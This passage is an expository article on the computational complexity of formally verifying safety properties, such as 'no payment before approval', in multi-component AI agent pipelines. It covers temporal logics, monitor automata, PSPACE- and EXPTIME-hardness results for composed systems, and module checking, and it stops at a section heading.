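# The computational complexity of verifying temporal safety properties of multi-component AI agent pipelines

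## Agent pipelines as state machines, and the safety properties checked on them

An AI agent pipeline is a set of components (language models, software tools, memory, human approval steps) that pass control and data to one another to carry out a task. An ordinary program, the orchestrator, decides which component runs next. Some pipelines book travel, edit code or move money, and a wrong step can be irreversible.

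Formal verification means trying to prove that a system never takes an unsafe step. Unlike testing, which covers only the runs that somebody tried, a proof covers every run of the system as modelled. In model checking, an algorithm takes a mathematical model of the system and a formula about the order of events, and decides whether every run of the model satisfies the formula. Amir Pnueli applied temporal logic, the language of such formulas, to computer programs in 1977. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson, and separately Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis, developed the first model-checking algorithms a few years later. The computational complexity of model checking describes how fast the algorithm's work grows as the pipeline gains components, memory or data.

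### A payment assistant

For example, an employee might ask a company's payment assistant to settle an invoice. A retriever built around a language model finds the invoice and the supplier's details. A person at an approval desk grants or refuses the request, and a payment tool sends the money. An orchestrator passes the work from one to the next.

Each component is, at any moment, in one of a few local states. The approval desk has four: idle, pending, approved and refused. The payment tool has five (idle, preparing, sending, sent, failed), the retriever six, and the orchestrator twelve, one for each point in its program where it can wait or branch. The pipeline's memory consists of ten yes/no flags, such as "supplier known" or "amount above limit", which can take 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of values. The composed state space, meaning all combinations of local states that the pipeline could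 be in, therefore has up to

12 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 1,024 = 1,474,560 states.

The description that produces that number lists only 47 local states, 27 for the four components and two for each of the ten flags. An eleventh flag would add two local states to the description but double the number of combinations. The figure of 1,474,560 is also an upper bound, since the assistant may never reach most of the combinations. For example, the payment tool should not be sending while the orchestrator is still waiting for its first request. The count also assumes that the pipeline is finite-state, meaning that it has a fixed, finite number of possible states however long it runs. A real assistant with a growing conversation history may not be finite-state.

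### Transition systems and their composition

Merz's tutorial *Model Checking* defines a transition system as a set S of states, a non-empty set I of initial states, a set A of actions, and a transition relation δ, which contains the triple (s, a, t) whenever action a can take the system from state s to state t. Every state must have at least one outgoing transition, so where a real system would halt, the modeller adds an action that leaves the state unchanged. A run is an infinite sequence of states s₀ s₁ s₂ … that starts in an initial state and follows a transition at each step.

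The modeller labels each state with the atomic propositions (yes/no facts) that are true in it, so that formulas can refer to states. The two that matter most for the payment assistant are *pay*, which is true whenever the payment tool is in its sending state, and *approve*, which is true whenever the desk is in its approved state.

Every component of the pipeline is a small transition system (a memory flag, for example, has two states), and synchronised composition combines them into a large one. A state of the composition is a tuple (s₁, …, sₙ) with one local state for each component. The composition can move by action a to (t₁, …, tₙ) exactly when every component that has a can move by a from sᵢ to tᵢ and every component that lacks a stays where it is, so tᵢ = sᵢ. The orchestrator and the desk share the action "request approval", which can happen only when the orchestrator is ready to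 make the request and the desk is idle. Both then move in one step. Only the retriever has the action "parse document", so it can occur between any two steps of the other components.

In *Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems*, Clarke, Emerson and Sistla (1986) treated the global state graph of a concurrent system as a finite structure on which an algorithm can evaluate a formula. This is called model checking because, in logic, a structure in which a formula is true is a "model" of that formula.

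Language models and human approvers don't follow a program that could be copied into δ, so the modeller usually treats them as nondeterministic. The model lists every answer the component may give and leaves all of them possible. Merz models a network attacker this way, in an example that carries over well to agent pipelines. In the Needham–Schroeder protocol, two parties, Alice and Bob, exchange three encrypted messages to convince each other of their identity. At any point, Merz's intruder may intercept a message, store it, replay it, or assemble a new one from what it has learnt. SPIN, a widely used model checker, took a fraction of a second to find a run in which Bob mistakes the intruder for Alice. Model checking had first revealed this flaw about 17 years after the protocol was published.

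Merz repaired the second message by adding Bob's name to it, and SPIN then verified all three requirements. This result holds only for the model, which had three agents, one protocol run for each honest party and an intruder able to remember a single message, so the check could not find attacks that need Alice or Bob to take part in more than one run. Similarly, a proof about a pipeline covers only the answers that the modeller allowed.

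### Two logics for the order of events

LTL, linear temporal logic, describes single runs. It adds a handful of temporal operators to the ordinary "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "implies" (⇒). At a given position of a run:

- X φ ("next") holds if φ holds at the following position.
- F φ ("eventually") holds if φ holds now or at some later position.
- G φ ("always") holds if φ holds now and at every later position.
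- φ U ψ ("until") holds if ψ holds now or later, and φ holds at every position before that.
- φ W ψ ("weak until") holds if φ U ψ holds, or if φ simply holds for ever.

A system satisfies an LTL formula when all its runs do.

Computation tree logic (CTL) describes the tree of possible futures. *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Branching-Time Model Checking* (Kupferman, Vardi and Wolper, 1999) distinguishes linear logics, in which each moment has one possible future, from branching logics, in which it may split into several. CTL therefore has two path quantifiers, A ("on all paths") and E ("on some path"), and one of them must come directly before every temporal operator. AG φ means that φ holds in every reachable state, and EF φ means that some path leads to a state where φ holds.

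CTL and LTL can each express properties that the other cannot. The CTL formula AG EF *idle* means that the assistant can always return to idle, even if it never does, and no LTL formula expresses that. No CTL formula is equivalent to the LTL formula F G p, which means that from some point on, p holds forever. Merz shows why the obvious candidate, AF AG p, fails. In his example, the system can loop forever in a state where p holds, or it can leave, pass once through a state where p is false, and then loop forever in a third state where p holds again. On every run, p eventually stays true, so F G p holds. But on the run that never leaves the first state, the system can always still move to the state where p is false, so AG p never becomes true and AF AG p fails.

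"No payment before approval" needs none of these subtleties, and both logics can express it. Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett, in *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*, observed that model checkers were slow to move from research into practice, and offered engineers a stock of recurring property shapes with ready formulas. The shape needed here is precedence, "S precedes P". In Specification Patterns' *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, the project's online table, it reads ¬P W S, which gives

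¬*pay* W *approve*.

The corresponding CTL table in Specification Patterns gives A[¬*pay* W *approve*]. An equivalence on the same page turns this into ¬E[¬*approve* U (*pay* ∧ ¬*approve*)], which means that no path reaches a payment without an approval at or before that point.

The formula uses weak until because an ordinary until would also require the desk to approve something eventually, and the desk should be allowed to refuse everything. The first approval satisfies the formula for the rest of the run, so a second, unapproved payment would not violate it. If *new* marks the start of each request, and the desk has returned to idle by then, G(*new* ⇒ (¬*pay* W *approve*)) requires a new approval before the first payment in each request. Even this stronger formula does not link the approval to a particular amount or payee. The simple version is enough for most of what follows.

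### Safety, liveness and bad prefixes

"No payment before approval" is a safety property, and safety properties are easier to check than temporal formulas in general. Kupferman and Vardi (2010), in *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, call a finite sequence a bad prefix for a property if no infinite continuation of it satisfies the property. They define a safety property as one for which every violating run has a bad prefix. Any finite sequence in which the tool sends money without the desk's prior approval is a bad prefix for the payment property, because later approval cannot undo the violation.

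Liveness properties are the counterpart of safety properties. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines a liveness property as one that every finite sequence can be extended to satisfy. "Every request eventually gets an answer" is a liveness property, because even after a thousand steps without an answer, one may still come.

Many properties are neither safety nor liveness properties. Alpern and Schneider's example is until. The property ¬*pay* U *approve* combines the safety property ¬*pay* W *approve* with the liveness property F *approve*. They proved that every property P of runs splits in this way. The safety part is the smallest safety property that contains P. It may allow some runs that P excludes, and the liveness part consists of all runs except those.

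A log of a running pipeline can prove that a safety property has failed, but because the log is always finite, it can never prove that a liveness property has failed. The technical meaning of "safety" is also narrower than the everyday one, since an assistant that ignores every request still satisfies "no payment before approval".

### The monitor automaton

Because a violation shows in a finite stretch, a finite automaton can watch for it. Such a monitor automaton reads the labels of the run one step at a time and enters a rejecting state on a bad prefix. The monitor for the payment rule has three states and starts in *waiting*:

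| Current state | Neither *pay* nor *approve* | *approve* true | *pay* true, *approve* false |
|---|---|---|---|
| waiting | waiting | cleared | violated |
| cleared | cleared | cleared | cleared |
| violated | violated | violated | violated |

Srivathsan (2015), in *Safety properties described by automata*, draws a three-state automaton of the same kind for the rule "if p₁ is true, p₂ must be true in the next step". His automaton is nondeterministic. It can stay in its first state for any number of steps, and a run that detects a violation must leave that state at an occurrence of p₁ before it is known whether p₂ will follow. The payment monitor is deterministic, so it can also run alongside a live system.

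An engineer can check the rule before deployment by composing the monitor with the pipeline, which gives at most 3 × 1,474,560 = 4,423,680 states, and searching for a reachable state whose monitor part is *violated*. If the search finds one, the path to it is a finite error trace that the engineer can read step by step. If it finds none, the rule holds on every run of the model. Checking an arbitrary LTL formula takes more work because the evidence of a violation may be an infinite run, so the algorithm has to look for a cycle that the system can repeat forever. Kupferman and Vardi point out that safety properties allow the simpler search.

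Kupferman and Vardi found that a monitor for an LTL safety formula can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula if it must accept every bad prefix. They then considered a weaker automaton, which need only accept at least one bad prefix of every violating run. For the safety formulas that people naturally write, this automaton is no larger than the one used in ordinary LTL model checking, which is singly exponential. The payment rule is short enough that it needs three states either way, but the difference matters when somebody compiles a whole page of policy into one formula.

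### What people want to check on agent systems

The most systematic list of candidate properties comes from Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik (2025), in *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems*. They started from two protocols in wide use, the Model Context Protocol, through which an agent calls tools, and Agent2Agent, through which agents delegate work to one another. From these they derived two models. One describes a host agent, which interprets a user's request, breaks it into a graph of sub-tasks, farms these out and assembles the results. The other describes the life of a single sub-task through eleven states, from CREATED to COMPLETED, CANCELED or ERROR, with retries and fallbacks on the way. They attached 16 temporal properties to the host agent (HP₁ to HP₁₆) and 14 to the sub-task (TL₁ to TL₁₄). Four of them give the flavour:

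| Property | In words | Formula, abridged | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| HP₁ | Every user request eventually gets a response | AG(request ⇒ AF response) | Liveness |
| HP₁₀ | A sub-task starts only after everything it depends on has finished | AG(invoke(t) ⇒ all parents of t completed) | **Safety** |
| TL₈ | A sub-task enters COMPLETED only from IN PROGRESS | AG(COMPLETED ⇒ previous state IN PROGRESS) | **Safety** |
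| HP₁₅ | The host agent can reach a state in which it replies | EF response | Reachability, not safety |

Allegrini and colleagues label ten of the thirty properties as safety. Three more, which they label "transition constraints", also meet the bad-prefix definition, because a single wrong step out of a FAILED or RETRY SCHEDULED state violates them. Of the remaining seventeen, fifteen have the form "whenever this, eventually that", and two are claims that some state is reachable. The payment rule closely resembles HP₁₀. Their example of safety, a financial planner that must not execute an investment before another agent has calculated the risk, has exactly the same form as the payment rule.

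The list is a specification. Allegrini and colleagues report no model-checker run on it, and they leave automatically deriving models from code to future work. A run would probably have shown that some of the formulas need correcting. HP₁₅ is worded as requiring that it is "always possible" to reach a reply, but its formula, EF *response*, means only that some path from the start leads to one. The stronger formula AG EF *response* would match the wording. TL₈ has a similar mismatch, since its wording concerns the moment a sub-task enters COMPLETED, but its formula constrains every moment spent there. A sub-task that stays finished has COMPLETED as its previous state one step later, which violates the formula unless the modeller takes "previous state" to mean the last different one.

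Another safety property, HP₉, requires that the host agent call an external tool or agent only if that entity has passed validation. The analysis assumes that the validation module works correctly, so a proof of HP₉ would show that validation came first, but not how good it was. The payment rule has the same limit, because a careless approval at the approval desk still satisfies it.

### The vocabulary of cost

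Complexity theory sorts yes/no problems by the time or memory that an algorithm needs in the worst case as the input grows. Six classes matter for pipelines, listed here from the smallest to the largest:

- **NL** contains the problems that a machine able to guess can solve with memory only logarithmic in the size of the input. Its standard example is whether a directed graph has a path from one node to another, which is exactly the monitor search once somebody has written out the whole graph.
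- **P** contains the problems solvable in time polynomial in the input, the usual stand-in for "feasible".
- **NP** contains the problems whose "yes" answers have a short certificate that a polynomial-time algorithm can check, such as an assignment that makes a Boolean formula true. In the mirror class, coNP, the "no" answers have one.
- **PSPACE** allows polynomial memory and any amount of time. Its standard example is the truth of a Boolean formula in which each variable carries a "for all" or a "there exists".
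- **EXPTIME** allows time exponential in a polynomial of the input size.
- **EXPSPACE** allows that much memory.

Each class contains the ones before it. Some of these containments are proven to be strict: NL is smaller than PSPACE, PSPACE is smaller than EXPSPACE, and P is smaller than EXPTIME. An EXPTIME-complete problem therefore has no polynomial-time algorithm.

A reduction efficiently translates every instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. If problem X reduces to problem Y, then Y is at least as hard as X. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every problem in the class reduces to it, so it is among the hardest in the class. *Is your Model Checker on Time?* (Aceto and Laroussinie, 1999), a study of systems with clocks, gives a typical reduction. It translates a quantified Boolean formula into a small automaton and a temporal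 formula, replacing each "there exists" with an "in some next step" operator and each "for all" with an "in every next step" operator. The automaton satisfies the temporal formula exactly when the Boolean formula is true. Deciding whether quantified Boolean formulas are true is PSPACE-complete, so a fast model checker for that logic would decide every problem in PSPACE fast.

Some problems are outside all these classes because they are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers them correctly on every input, however much time and memory it has. The classic example is deciding whether an arbitrary program halts. Undecidability and hardness describe whole families of inputs, so a particular pipeline from a hard family may still be easy to check, and verification tools rely on this.

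A model checker takes two inputs, the system and the formula, so anyone stating a complexity bound needs to specify which of them can grow. Aceto and Laroussinie take this distinction from Orna Lichtenstein and Amir Pnueli. Combined complexity measures the resources needed as a function of the size of both inputs together. Program complexity holds the formula fixed and lets only the system grow, and specification complexity does the reverse. For one of the clock logics that Aceto and Laroussinie studied, model checking is PSPACE-complete in the combined measure, but its program complexity is in P if the automaton's time constants are written in unary, so the difficulty comes from the formula. Program complexity is often the more useful measure for a pipeline, because rules like "no payment before approval" stay short while the system grows.

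The size of a system is ambiguous. For the payment assistant, it can mean the 1,474,560 states of the composed graph or the 47 local states of the description that engineers write. An algorithm that is fast relative to the size of the composed graph may take time exponential in the size of the description.

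## Theorems on finite pipelines: what composition costs

Model checking is fast when the input is an explicit graph, such as the payment assistant's graph with all 1,474,560 states and every transition written out. For a fixed formula, LTL and CTL both have algorithms whose running time grows linearly with the size of the graph. The difficulty arises when the input is a list of components and the algorithm has to construct the graph itself.

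### Checking a graph that is written out in full

The LTL algorithm looks for a run that violates the formula. Bulling, Dix and Jamroga, in *Model Checking Logics of Strategic Ability*, sketch the usual method:

1. Negate the formula and translate the result into a Büchi automaton. This is a finite automaton that reads an infinite run and accepts it if it can pass through an accepting state infinitely often. Here it accepts exactly the runs that violate the original formula.
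2. Form the product of the automaton and the graph, whose states are pairs of an automaton state and a system state.
3. Search the product for a reachable cycle that contains an accepting state. The formula holds if there is no such cycle.

A run violates the liveness property "every request eventually gets an answer", G(*request* ⇒ F *answer*), if a request arrives and no answer comes from then on. A two-state automaton recognises such runs. It starts in *watching* and can stay there for any number of steps. At any step with a request and no answer, it may move to the accepting state *unanswered*, where it can remain only as long as no answer comes. The product has at most 2 × 1,474,560 = 2,949,120 states. In a reachable cycle in *unanswered*, the orchestrator might keep sending the same unreadable invoice back to the retriever. The engineer gets a finite path to the cycle, followed by the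 cycle itself.

To find such cycles, the algorithm splits the product into strongly connected components, which are the largest sets of states in which every state can reach every other. This takes linear time, so the whole check takes time O(|M|) · 2^O(|φ|), where |M| is the number of transitions in the graph and |φ| the length of the formula. The exponential factor comes from the automaton, because in the general construction each of its states is a guess about which subformulas currently hold, and one more subformula can double the number of guesses.

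Prasad Sistla and Edmund Clarke proved in 1985 that LTL model checking is PSPACE-complete in the combined size of the system and the formula. *The Complexity of Propositional Linear Temporal Logics in Simple Cases* (Demri and Schnoebelen, 2002) describes this result as well known. A simpler reduction proves only coNP-hardness, but it shows how a formula can make a small graph hard to check. A Hamiltonian path visits every node of a directed graph exactly once, and deciding whether a graph has one is NP-complete. The reduction treats the graph as a transition system in which a run may start at any node, and adds a sink state that every node can move to and no run can leave. A run visits every node exactly once if it satisfies F v ∧ G(v ⇒ X G ¬v) for every node v. The negation of the conjunction of these formulas therefore holds on all runs exactly when the graph has no Hamiltonian path.

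The formula in this reduction mentions every node of the graph, unlike a rule such as "no payment before approval". Demri, Laroussinie and Schnoebelen (2002) observe in *A Parametric Analysis of the State Explosion Problem in Model Checking* that in practice formulas are small and systems are huge, which is why people often describe LTL model checking as a linear-time problem.

CTL avoids the exponential factor. The labelling algorithm of Clarke, Emerson and Sistla works from the smallest subformulas outwards and computes the set of states where each one holds. For EX ψ ("some next state satisfies ψ"), it takes all predecessors of the ψ-states. For E[ψ₁ U ψ₂], it starts with the ψ₂-states and keeps adding predecessors that satisfy ψ₁ until nothing changes. For EG ψ ("ψ holds forever on some path"), it starts with the ψ-states and keeps removing those with no successor left in the set.

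The CTL form of the payment rule is ¬E[¬*approve* U (*pay* ∧ ¬*approve*)]. The algorithm marks every state in which the tool is sending money while the desk is not in its approved state, then works backwards through states without approval. The rule fails if the marking reaches the initial state. Each subformula requires at most one pass over the transitions, so the total time is O(|M| · |φ|). Bulling and colleagues list CTL model checking as P-complete.

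The two logics no longer differ in complexity when the formula is fixed. Kupferman and colleagues proved that the program complexity of model checking is NL-complete for both CTL and CTL*, which contains CTL and LTL. Checking a fixed formula on an explicit graph is therefore about as hard as finding a path from one node to another.

### Proving that composed reachability is PSPACE-complete

Engineers describe a pipeline by its components, so the natural input for the payment assistant is a list of its 47 local states and their transitions. The simplest safety question is whether the composition can reach a given bad state, and deciding this from such a description is PSPACE-complete.

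The first half follows from counting the memory a search needs. One composed state of the assistant fits into 22 bits: four for the orchestrator, three each for the retriever and the payment tool, two for the desk and one for each of the ten flags. A nondeterministic machine can hold one state, guess a successor, check component by component that the move is legal, and then overwrite the old state with the new one. A shortest path to a bad state never repeats a state, so the machine can stop after 1,474,560 steps, the number of composed states. Counting the steps takes another 21 bits. In general, the memory grows with the number of components and the logarithm of their sizes.

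Real machines cannot guess, but Savitch's theorem of 1970 shows how to remove the guessing while at most squaring the memory. To decide whether state t is reachable from state s within 2ⁱ steps, the algorithm tries every state m as a midpoint. It checks whether s can reach m within 2ⁱ⁻¹ steps, then reuses the same memory to check whether m can reach t within 2ⁱ⁻¹ steps. For the payment assistant, the algorithm needs 21 levels of recursion and stores three states at each, or about 1,400 bits in all. However, it is impractical to run because it can make up to roughly 10¹³⁶ recursive calls.

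Practical tools therefore use more memory to save time. They search on the fly, generating successors only when the search reaches them. They also keep a table of visited states and stop at the first violation. Kupferman and colleagues acknowledge that their own low-memory algorithm would also have to store intermediate results to be practical.

The second half of the proof turns an arbitrary computation with limited memory into a pipeline. Demri and colleagues give a particularly clean construction. It starts from a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which has a finite control, a tape divided into cells, and a head that reads and writes one cell at a time. If the machine never uses more than s cells, s + 2 components can imitate it:

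- Each tape cell has its own component, whose local state is the symbol in the cell.
- One component stores the control state.
- One component stores the position of the head.

A typical rule t of the machine has the form "in control state q, on reading a, write b, switch to q′ and move right". The shared-action composition used for the payment assistant has one action (t, i) for each rule t and position i. Three components take part in each action, with cell i going from a to b, the control from q to q′, and the head from i to i + 1. The other cells lack the action, so they stay as they are. If cell i holds a symbol other than a, it has no transition for (t, i), and the action cannot happen.

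Each step of the composition is then exactly one step of the machine. The tape cells start with the machine's input, and the composition can reach an accepting control state exactly when the machine accepts that input. The translation takes only polynomial time. For a machine with 100 cells, three symbols and ten control states, the components have 300 + 10 + 100 = 410 local states in total, while the composition has up to 3¹⁰⁰ × 10 × 100, or about 5 × 10⁵⁰. A polynomial-time algorithm for composed reachability would therefore solve every problem in PSPACE in polynomial time. Proving that the bad state is unreachable is just as hard, because reversing the output of a deterministic algorithm for one question answers the other.

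Kupferman and colleagues use a variant with only one process per tape cell, in which the process under the head also stores the control state. As printed, their action labels name only the cell that the head moves to, so a third, neighbouring process also has the action and blocks it. A small repair is to name both cells of the move in each label. Kupferman and colleagues credit the underlying hardness result to Dexter Kozen, who showed in 1977 that deciding whether some word is accepted by every automaton in a collection of finite automata is PSPACE-complete. Kozen's problem is already a composed reachability problem, in which the automata move together on each letter and the target is a state where all of them accept.

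The construction does not require a language model. The Turing machine can be deterministic, and Demri and colleagues found that the problem is no easier when the components are deterministic. An orchestrator written in ordinary code can be hard to check if it can read and write enough memory flags, because the flags can serve as the tape. Uncertainty about a model's answers adds transitions, but the worst case is PSPACE-complete with or without it.

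### State explosion and very long error traces

The gap between the size of the description and the size of the graph is called state explosion. *On the Complexity of Verifying Concurrent Transition Systems* (Harel, Kupferman and Vardi, 2002) illustrates it with a binary counter. Each of n components stores one bit and flips it when all the lower bits are 1. Starting from all zeros, the system goes through all 2ⁿ combinations before repeating one. If each component also has a carry bit, the description grows only linearly with n.

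If the bad state is the one in which every bit is 1, the only path to it has 2ⁿ − 1 steps. For 50 bits, that is about 10¹⁵ steps, too many for a test to run or an engineer to read. Because error traces can be this long, a full trace can't serve as the short certificate that membership in NP requires, unless the pipeline's structure limits the length of its runs.

### Why CTL loses its advantage

The CTL labelling algorithm keeps a mark for every state of the graph, so on a composed system it may need memory exponential in the size of the system's description. Kupferman and colleagues replaced it with a top-down algorithm that starts from the initial state, evaluates subformulas only where needed, and recomputes values instead of storing them. For a formula of length m and a graph of size n, it uses O(m log²(mn)) memory. A composed graph is at most exponentially larger than its description,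 so log n is polynomial in the size of the description, and CTL model checking of composed systems is in PSPACE.

CTL model checking of a composed pipeline is PSPACE-complete even when the formula is fixed, because the reduction from Turing machines uses the same short formula, EF *accept*, for every machine. Harel and colleagues state the same result for LTL. Switching from LTL to CTL or keeping the rules short therefore does not improve the worst-case complexity class.

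Composition raises the complexity even more for the alternation-free μ-calculus, a logic in which formulas can refer to themselves recursively. Like CTL, it can be checked in linear time on explicit graphs, but Kupferman and colleagues proved that checking it on composed systems is EXPTIME-complete, again for a fixed formula. Their formula can switch between "in some next state" and "in every next state" any number of times, which amounts to a game in which two players take turns and one tries to reach *accept*. In CTL, the length of the formula limits the number of switches.

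### Does it help to have only a few components?

Many agent pipelines have only three or four components, so it matters whether the exponential growth in checking time affects only large pipelines. Demri and colleagues studied this question using parameterised complexity, a theory developed by Rod Downey and Michael Fellows that measures complexity as a function of both the input size n and a parameter k. Here n is the total size of the components and k is their number. The composed graph has size O(nᵏ), so the check takes polynomial time for any fixed k.

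But the exponent still grows with k. Downey and Fellows call a problem fixed-parameter tractable if an algorithm solves it in time f(k) · nᶜ, where f can be any computable function and the exponent c does not depend on k. If every component doubles in size, a running time of nᵏ increases by a factor of 2ᵏ, or 1,024 for ten components, while a running time of f(k) · n² increases by a factor of four for any number of components.

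Some hard problems do have algorithms of the second kind. Finding a cycle of length k in a graph and finding a clique of size k (k nodes all connected to one another) are both NP-complete, but the cycle problem is fixed-parameter tractable and the clique problem seems not to be. Demri and colleagues found that composed reachability resembles the clique problem and is probably harder. They proved that composed reachability is equivalent, in the parameterised sense, to deciding whether a nondeterministic Turing machine can accept using at most k tape cells.

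The construction with one component per cell proves one direction of that equivalence by turning k cells into k + 2 components. In the other direction, a Turing machine stores each component's local state in its own tape cell and updates the cells after every joint action. A pipeline with k components is thus about as hard to check as a machine with k memory cells, each of which can hold any of n symbols.

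Downey and Fellows defined a hierarchy of parameterised problems that runs from the fixed-parameter tractable ones (FPT) through W[1] and AW[P] to XP, which contains the problems with nᵏ-type algorithms. Researchers generally regard W[1]-hard problems as intractable. Composed reachability is AW[P]-hard, which is much higher in the hierarchy. Model checking for LTL and CTL is also AW[P]-hard when the parameter is the number of components and the length of the formula together.

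The problem remains hard when the number of steps is also limited. Demri and colleagues also studied a tiny fragment of LTL that has only atomic propositions, "next" and "or". The problem is whether some run satisfies the formula, so j copies of "next" in front of *pay* test whether a payment can happen after exactly j steps. Even for this fragment, the problem is W[1]-complete, so an algorithm whose exponent doesn't depend on the number of components or steps is unlikely to exist.

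For a pipeline with three components of moderate size, n³ may still be manageable. The result is more worrying for pipelines with few components but large local state, such as three agents that each have thousands of possible memory contents, because the exponent k then applies to a large n.

### Comparing one composed pipeline with another

An engineer who replaces an approved pipeline may want to check that the new version can't do anything the old one couldn't. Harel and colleagues call this implementation verification and study two forms of it. Trace containment requires that the old system can produce every sequence of observable labels that the new one can. Simulation is stricter. It requires a relation between the states of the two systems such that related states have the same labels, and from any pair of related states, the old system can match every step of the new one with a step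 that leads to related states again.

Suppose the old assistant decides at random, when a request arrives, whether the desk will later approve or refuse it, while the new one leaves the decision to the desk. Both produce the same sequences of events, so containment holds. Simulation fails because the old assistant has no state that matches the new assistant's state while the request is pending, when both outcomes are still possible.

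Harel and colleagues compare the cost for single graphs and for composed systems as follows:

| Problem | Two explicit graphs | Two composed systems |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | PSPACE-complete | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Containment, old system fixed | NL-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Simulation | P-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Simulation, old system fixed | P-complete | EXPTIME-complete |

Containment is hard to check because the old system may be nondeterministic. After a given sequence of events, it could be in any of several states, so the algorithm must track all of them. When the old system is built from several components, there can be exponentially many such states. In the hardness proof, the new system is tiny and all the difficulty comes from the old one, which uses a binary counter to compare symbols exponentially far apart.

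When the old system is fixed, checking containment is in no higher a complexity class than ordinary model checking. The same holds for the payment rule, where a three-state monitor takes the place of the old system. Fixing the old system doesn't make simulation easier in the same way, because matching steps one by one is still a game between two players. Containment is sufficient for safety rules, because if every run of the old pipeline satisfies an LTL rule and the new pipeline has no additional traces, the new pipeline satisfies the rule too.

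### Inputs from users and other outsiders

The assistant modelled so far is a closed system, in which the transitions from each state fully describe what can happen next. A real assistant is open, since its behaviour depends on users, approvers and the contents of web pages. If each of these can supply only finitely many inputs, the model stays finite-state, but it is no longer obvious what it means for the pipeline to satisfy a formula.

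*Module checking* (Kupferman, Vardi and Wolper, 2001) requires an open system to satisfy its specification in every possible environment. At each point where the environment chooses, it may rule out some of the available transitions, as long as it leaves at least one. Each way of doing this prunes the tree of possible futures, and the specification must hold in every pruned tree.

For example, AG EF *idle* (the assistant can always return to idle) holds under ordinary model checking if a pending desk can approve or refuse the request and the assistant can then finish. But if the model also allows the desk to stay pending, an approver who never answers removes both options. The resulting tree contains a path that never returns to idle and has no branch that does, so the formula fails module checking.

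Ordinary model checking evaluates a CTL formula on one tree, while module checking evaluates it on every tree that an environment could produce, including trees from environments that choose differently on different visits to the same state. Searching for an environment that violates the formula resembles CTL satisfiability, which asks whether any tree satisfies a given formula. Module checking is EXPTIME-complete for CTL and 2EXPTIME-complete for CTL*, even on an explicit graph. When the formula is fixed, CTL module checking is P-complete, whereas ordinary CTL model checking is NL-complete.

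This increase does not apply to universal safety properties. Pruning can remove paths but never add any, so if every path of the full tree satisfies "no payment before approval", every path of a pruned tree does too. Module checking also covers the full tree, since the environment may leave all its options open. Module checking and model checking therefore give the same answer for every LTL formula, and for CTL formulas that quantify only over all paths.

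A modeller can therefore check the payment rule against a hostile user by treating the user as nondeterministic, like a language model under the oracle treatment, and running an ordinary model checker. Kupferman, Vardi and Wolper also found that existing tools work correctly, or need only easy adjustments, for properties of the form "possibly" and "always possibly", such as AG EF *idle*. The high complexity therefore arises only for more complicated mixtures of the two quantifiers.

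### The same problem in different complexity classes

Jamroga's *Easy Yet Hard* shows how much a complexity result depends on how one represents the system and measures its size. Its main example besides CTL is alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which can express that a group of agents has a strategy to enforce some outcome whatever the other agents do. The class Δ₃ᵖ in its results lies between NP and PSPACE.

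| Input and measure | CTL | ATL |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit graph, measured in transitions | P-complete | P-complete |
| Explicit graph, measured in states and agents | P-complete | Δ₃ᵖ-complete |
| Components, measured in local states and agents | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete |

The ATL results in the first two rows can both be true because agents move simultaneously. If ten agents have three choices each, a state has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 joint moves. An algorithm that processes each joint move once takes time linear in the length of the list of joint moves, but exponential in the number of agents.

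CTL has a similar problem if the input contains a function that computes the next state instead of a list of transitions. Bulling and colleagues proved that CTL model checking is then complete for Δ₂ᵖ, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with an NP oracle. Suppose each agent chooses the value of one Boolean variable, and the next state is *yes* if a given formula over these variables is true. Deciding whether the system can move to *yes* is then Boolean satisfiability, which is NP-complete. If an orchestrator computes its next step from the simultaneous outputs of many components, checking whether a single transition is possible can be just as hard.

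Describing a system by its components can even change which of two problems is harder. On explicit graphs measured in transitions, ATL is harder to check for agents that see only part of the system's state and have no memory of the past than for agents that see all of it. On component descriptions, the order reverses, because checking is PSPACE-complete for limited information and EXPTIME-complete for full information. Jamroga attributes this to the number of strategies. An agent with full information can choose a different action in each global state, so it has doubly exponentially many strategies in the size of the description, while an agent with limited information has only exponentially many.

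Anyone who claims that a tool verifies agent pipelines "in polynomial time" therefore needs to specify whether the input is the graph or the list of components. Jamroga also argues that experiments with real tools are as necessary as theoretical analysis, because a single complexity class may be a poor guide to how hard practical cases are.

### What the hardness results assume

Because composed reachability is PSPACE-hard, it has a polynomial-time algorithm only if P = PSPACE. Most complexity theorists expect the two classes to differ, but the question appears to be open as of December 2026, so a fast algorithm may still exist. A proof that P ≠ NP, which is also an open question, would rule one out, because PSPACE contains NP. P ≠ PSPACE is the weaker statement, so somebody could prove it first.

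The parameterised results need a stronger assumption than P ≠ PSPACE, which rules out a polynomial-time algorithm for composed reachability but is not known to rule out a fixed-parameter tractable one, which takes time f(k) · nᶜ. Demri and colleagues rule that out only by assuming that the hierarchy of Downey and Fellows does not collapse.

Several other bounds need no such assumption, because they follow from separations between classes that are already proven:

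- Logarithmic memory is enough for a machine that can guess to solve reachability on an explicit graph, but not on a composed description, so composition provably increases the memory needed.
- There is no polynomial-time algorithm for simulation between composed systems or for CTL module checking.
- Trace containment between composed systems cannot be solved in polynomial memory.
- FPT is strictly smaller than XP. Demri and colleagues showed that model checking the full μ-calculus on k composed components is XP-complete, so no algorithm with a fixed exponent exists for it.

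The payment assistant, even with its monitor, is small enough for an ordinary computer to search completely, and a proof that P ≠ PSPACE would not change that.

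## Theorems on memory, sub-agents and message queues: when a pipeline stops being finite-state

The bounds on composed pipelines assume that every component has a fixed number of local states. The payment assistant meets this assumption because its memory consists of ten yes/no flags. But many real agents keep a growing history, start sub-agents that start further sub-agents, exchange messages through queues, or write and run programs. Each of these features can give a pipeline infinitely many states. Checking a fixed safety rule still takes only polynomial time when delegation is unlimited, but no algorithm can check it on every pipeline with an unlimited message queue.

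### A language model with a fixed context window

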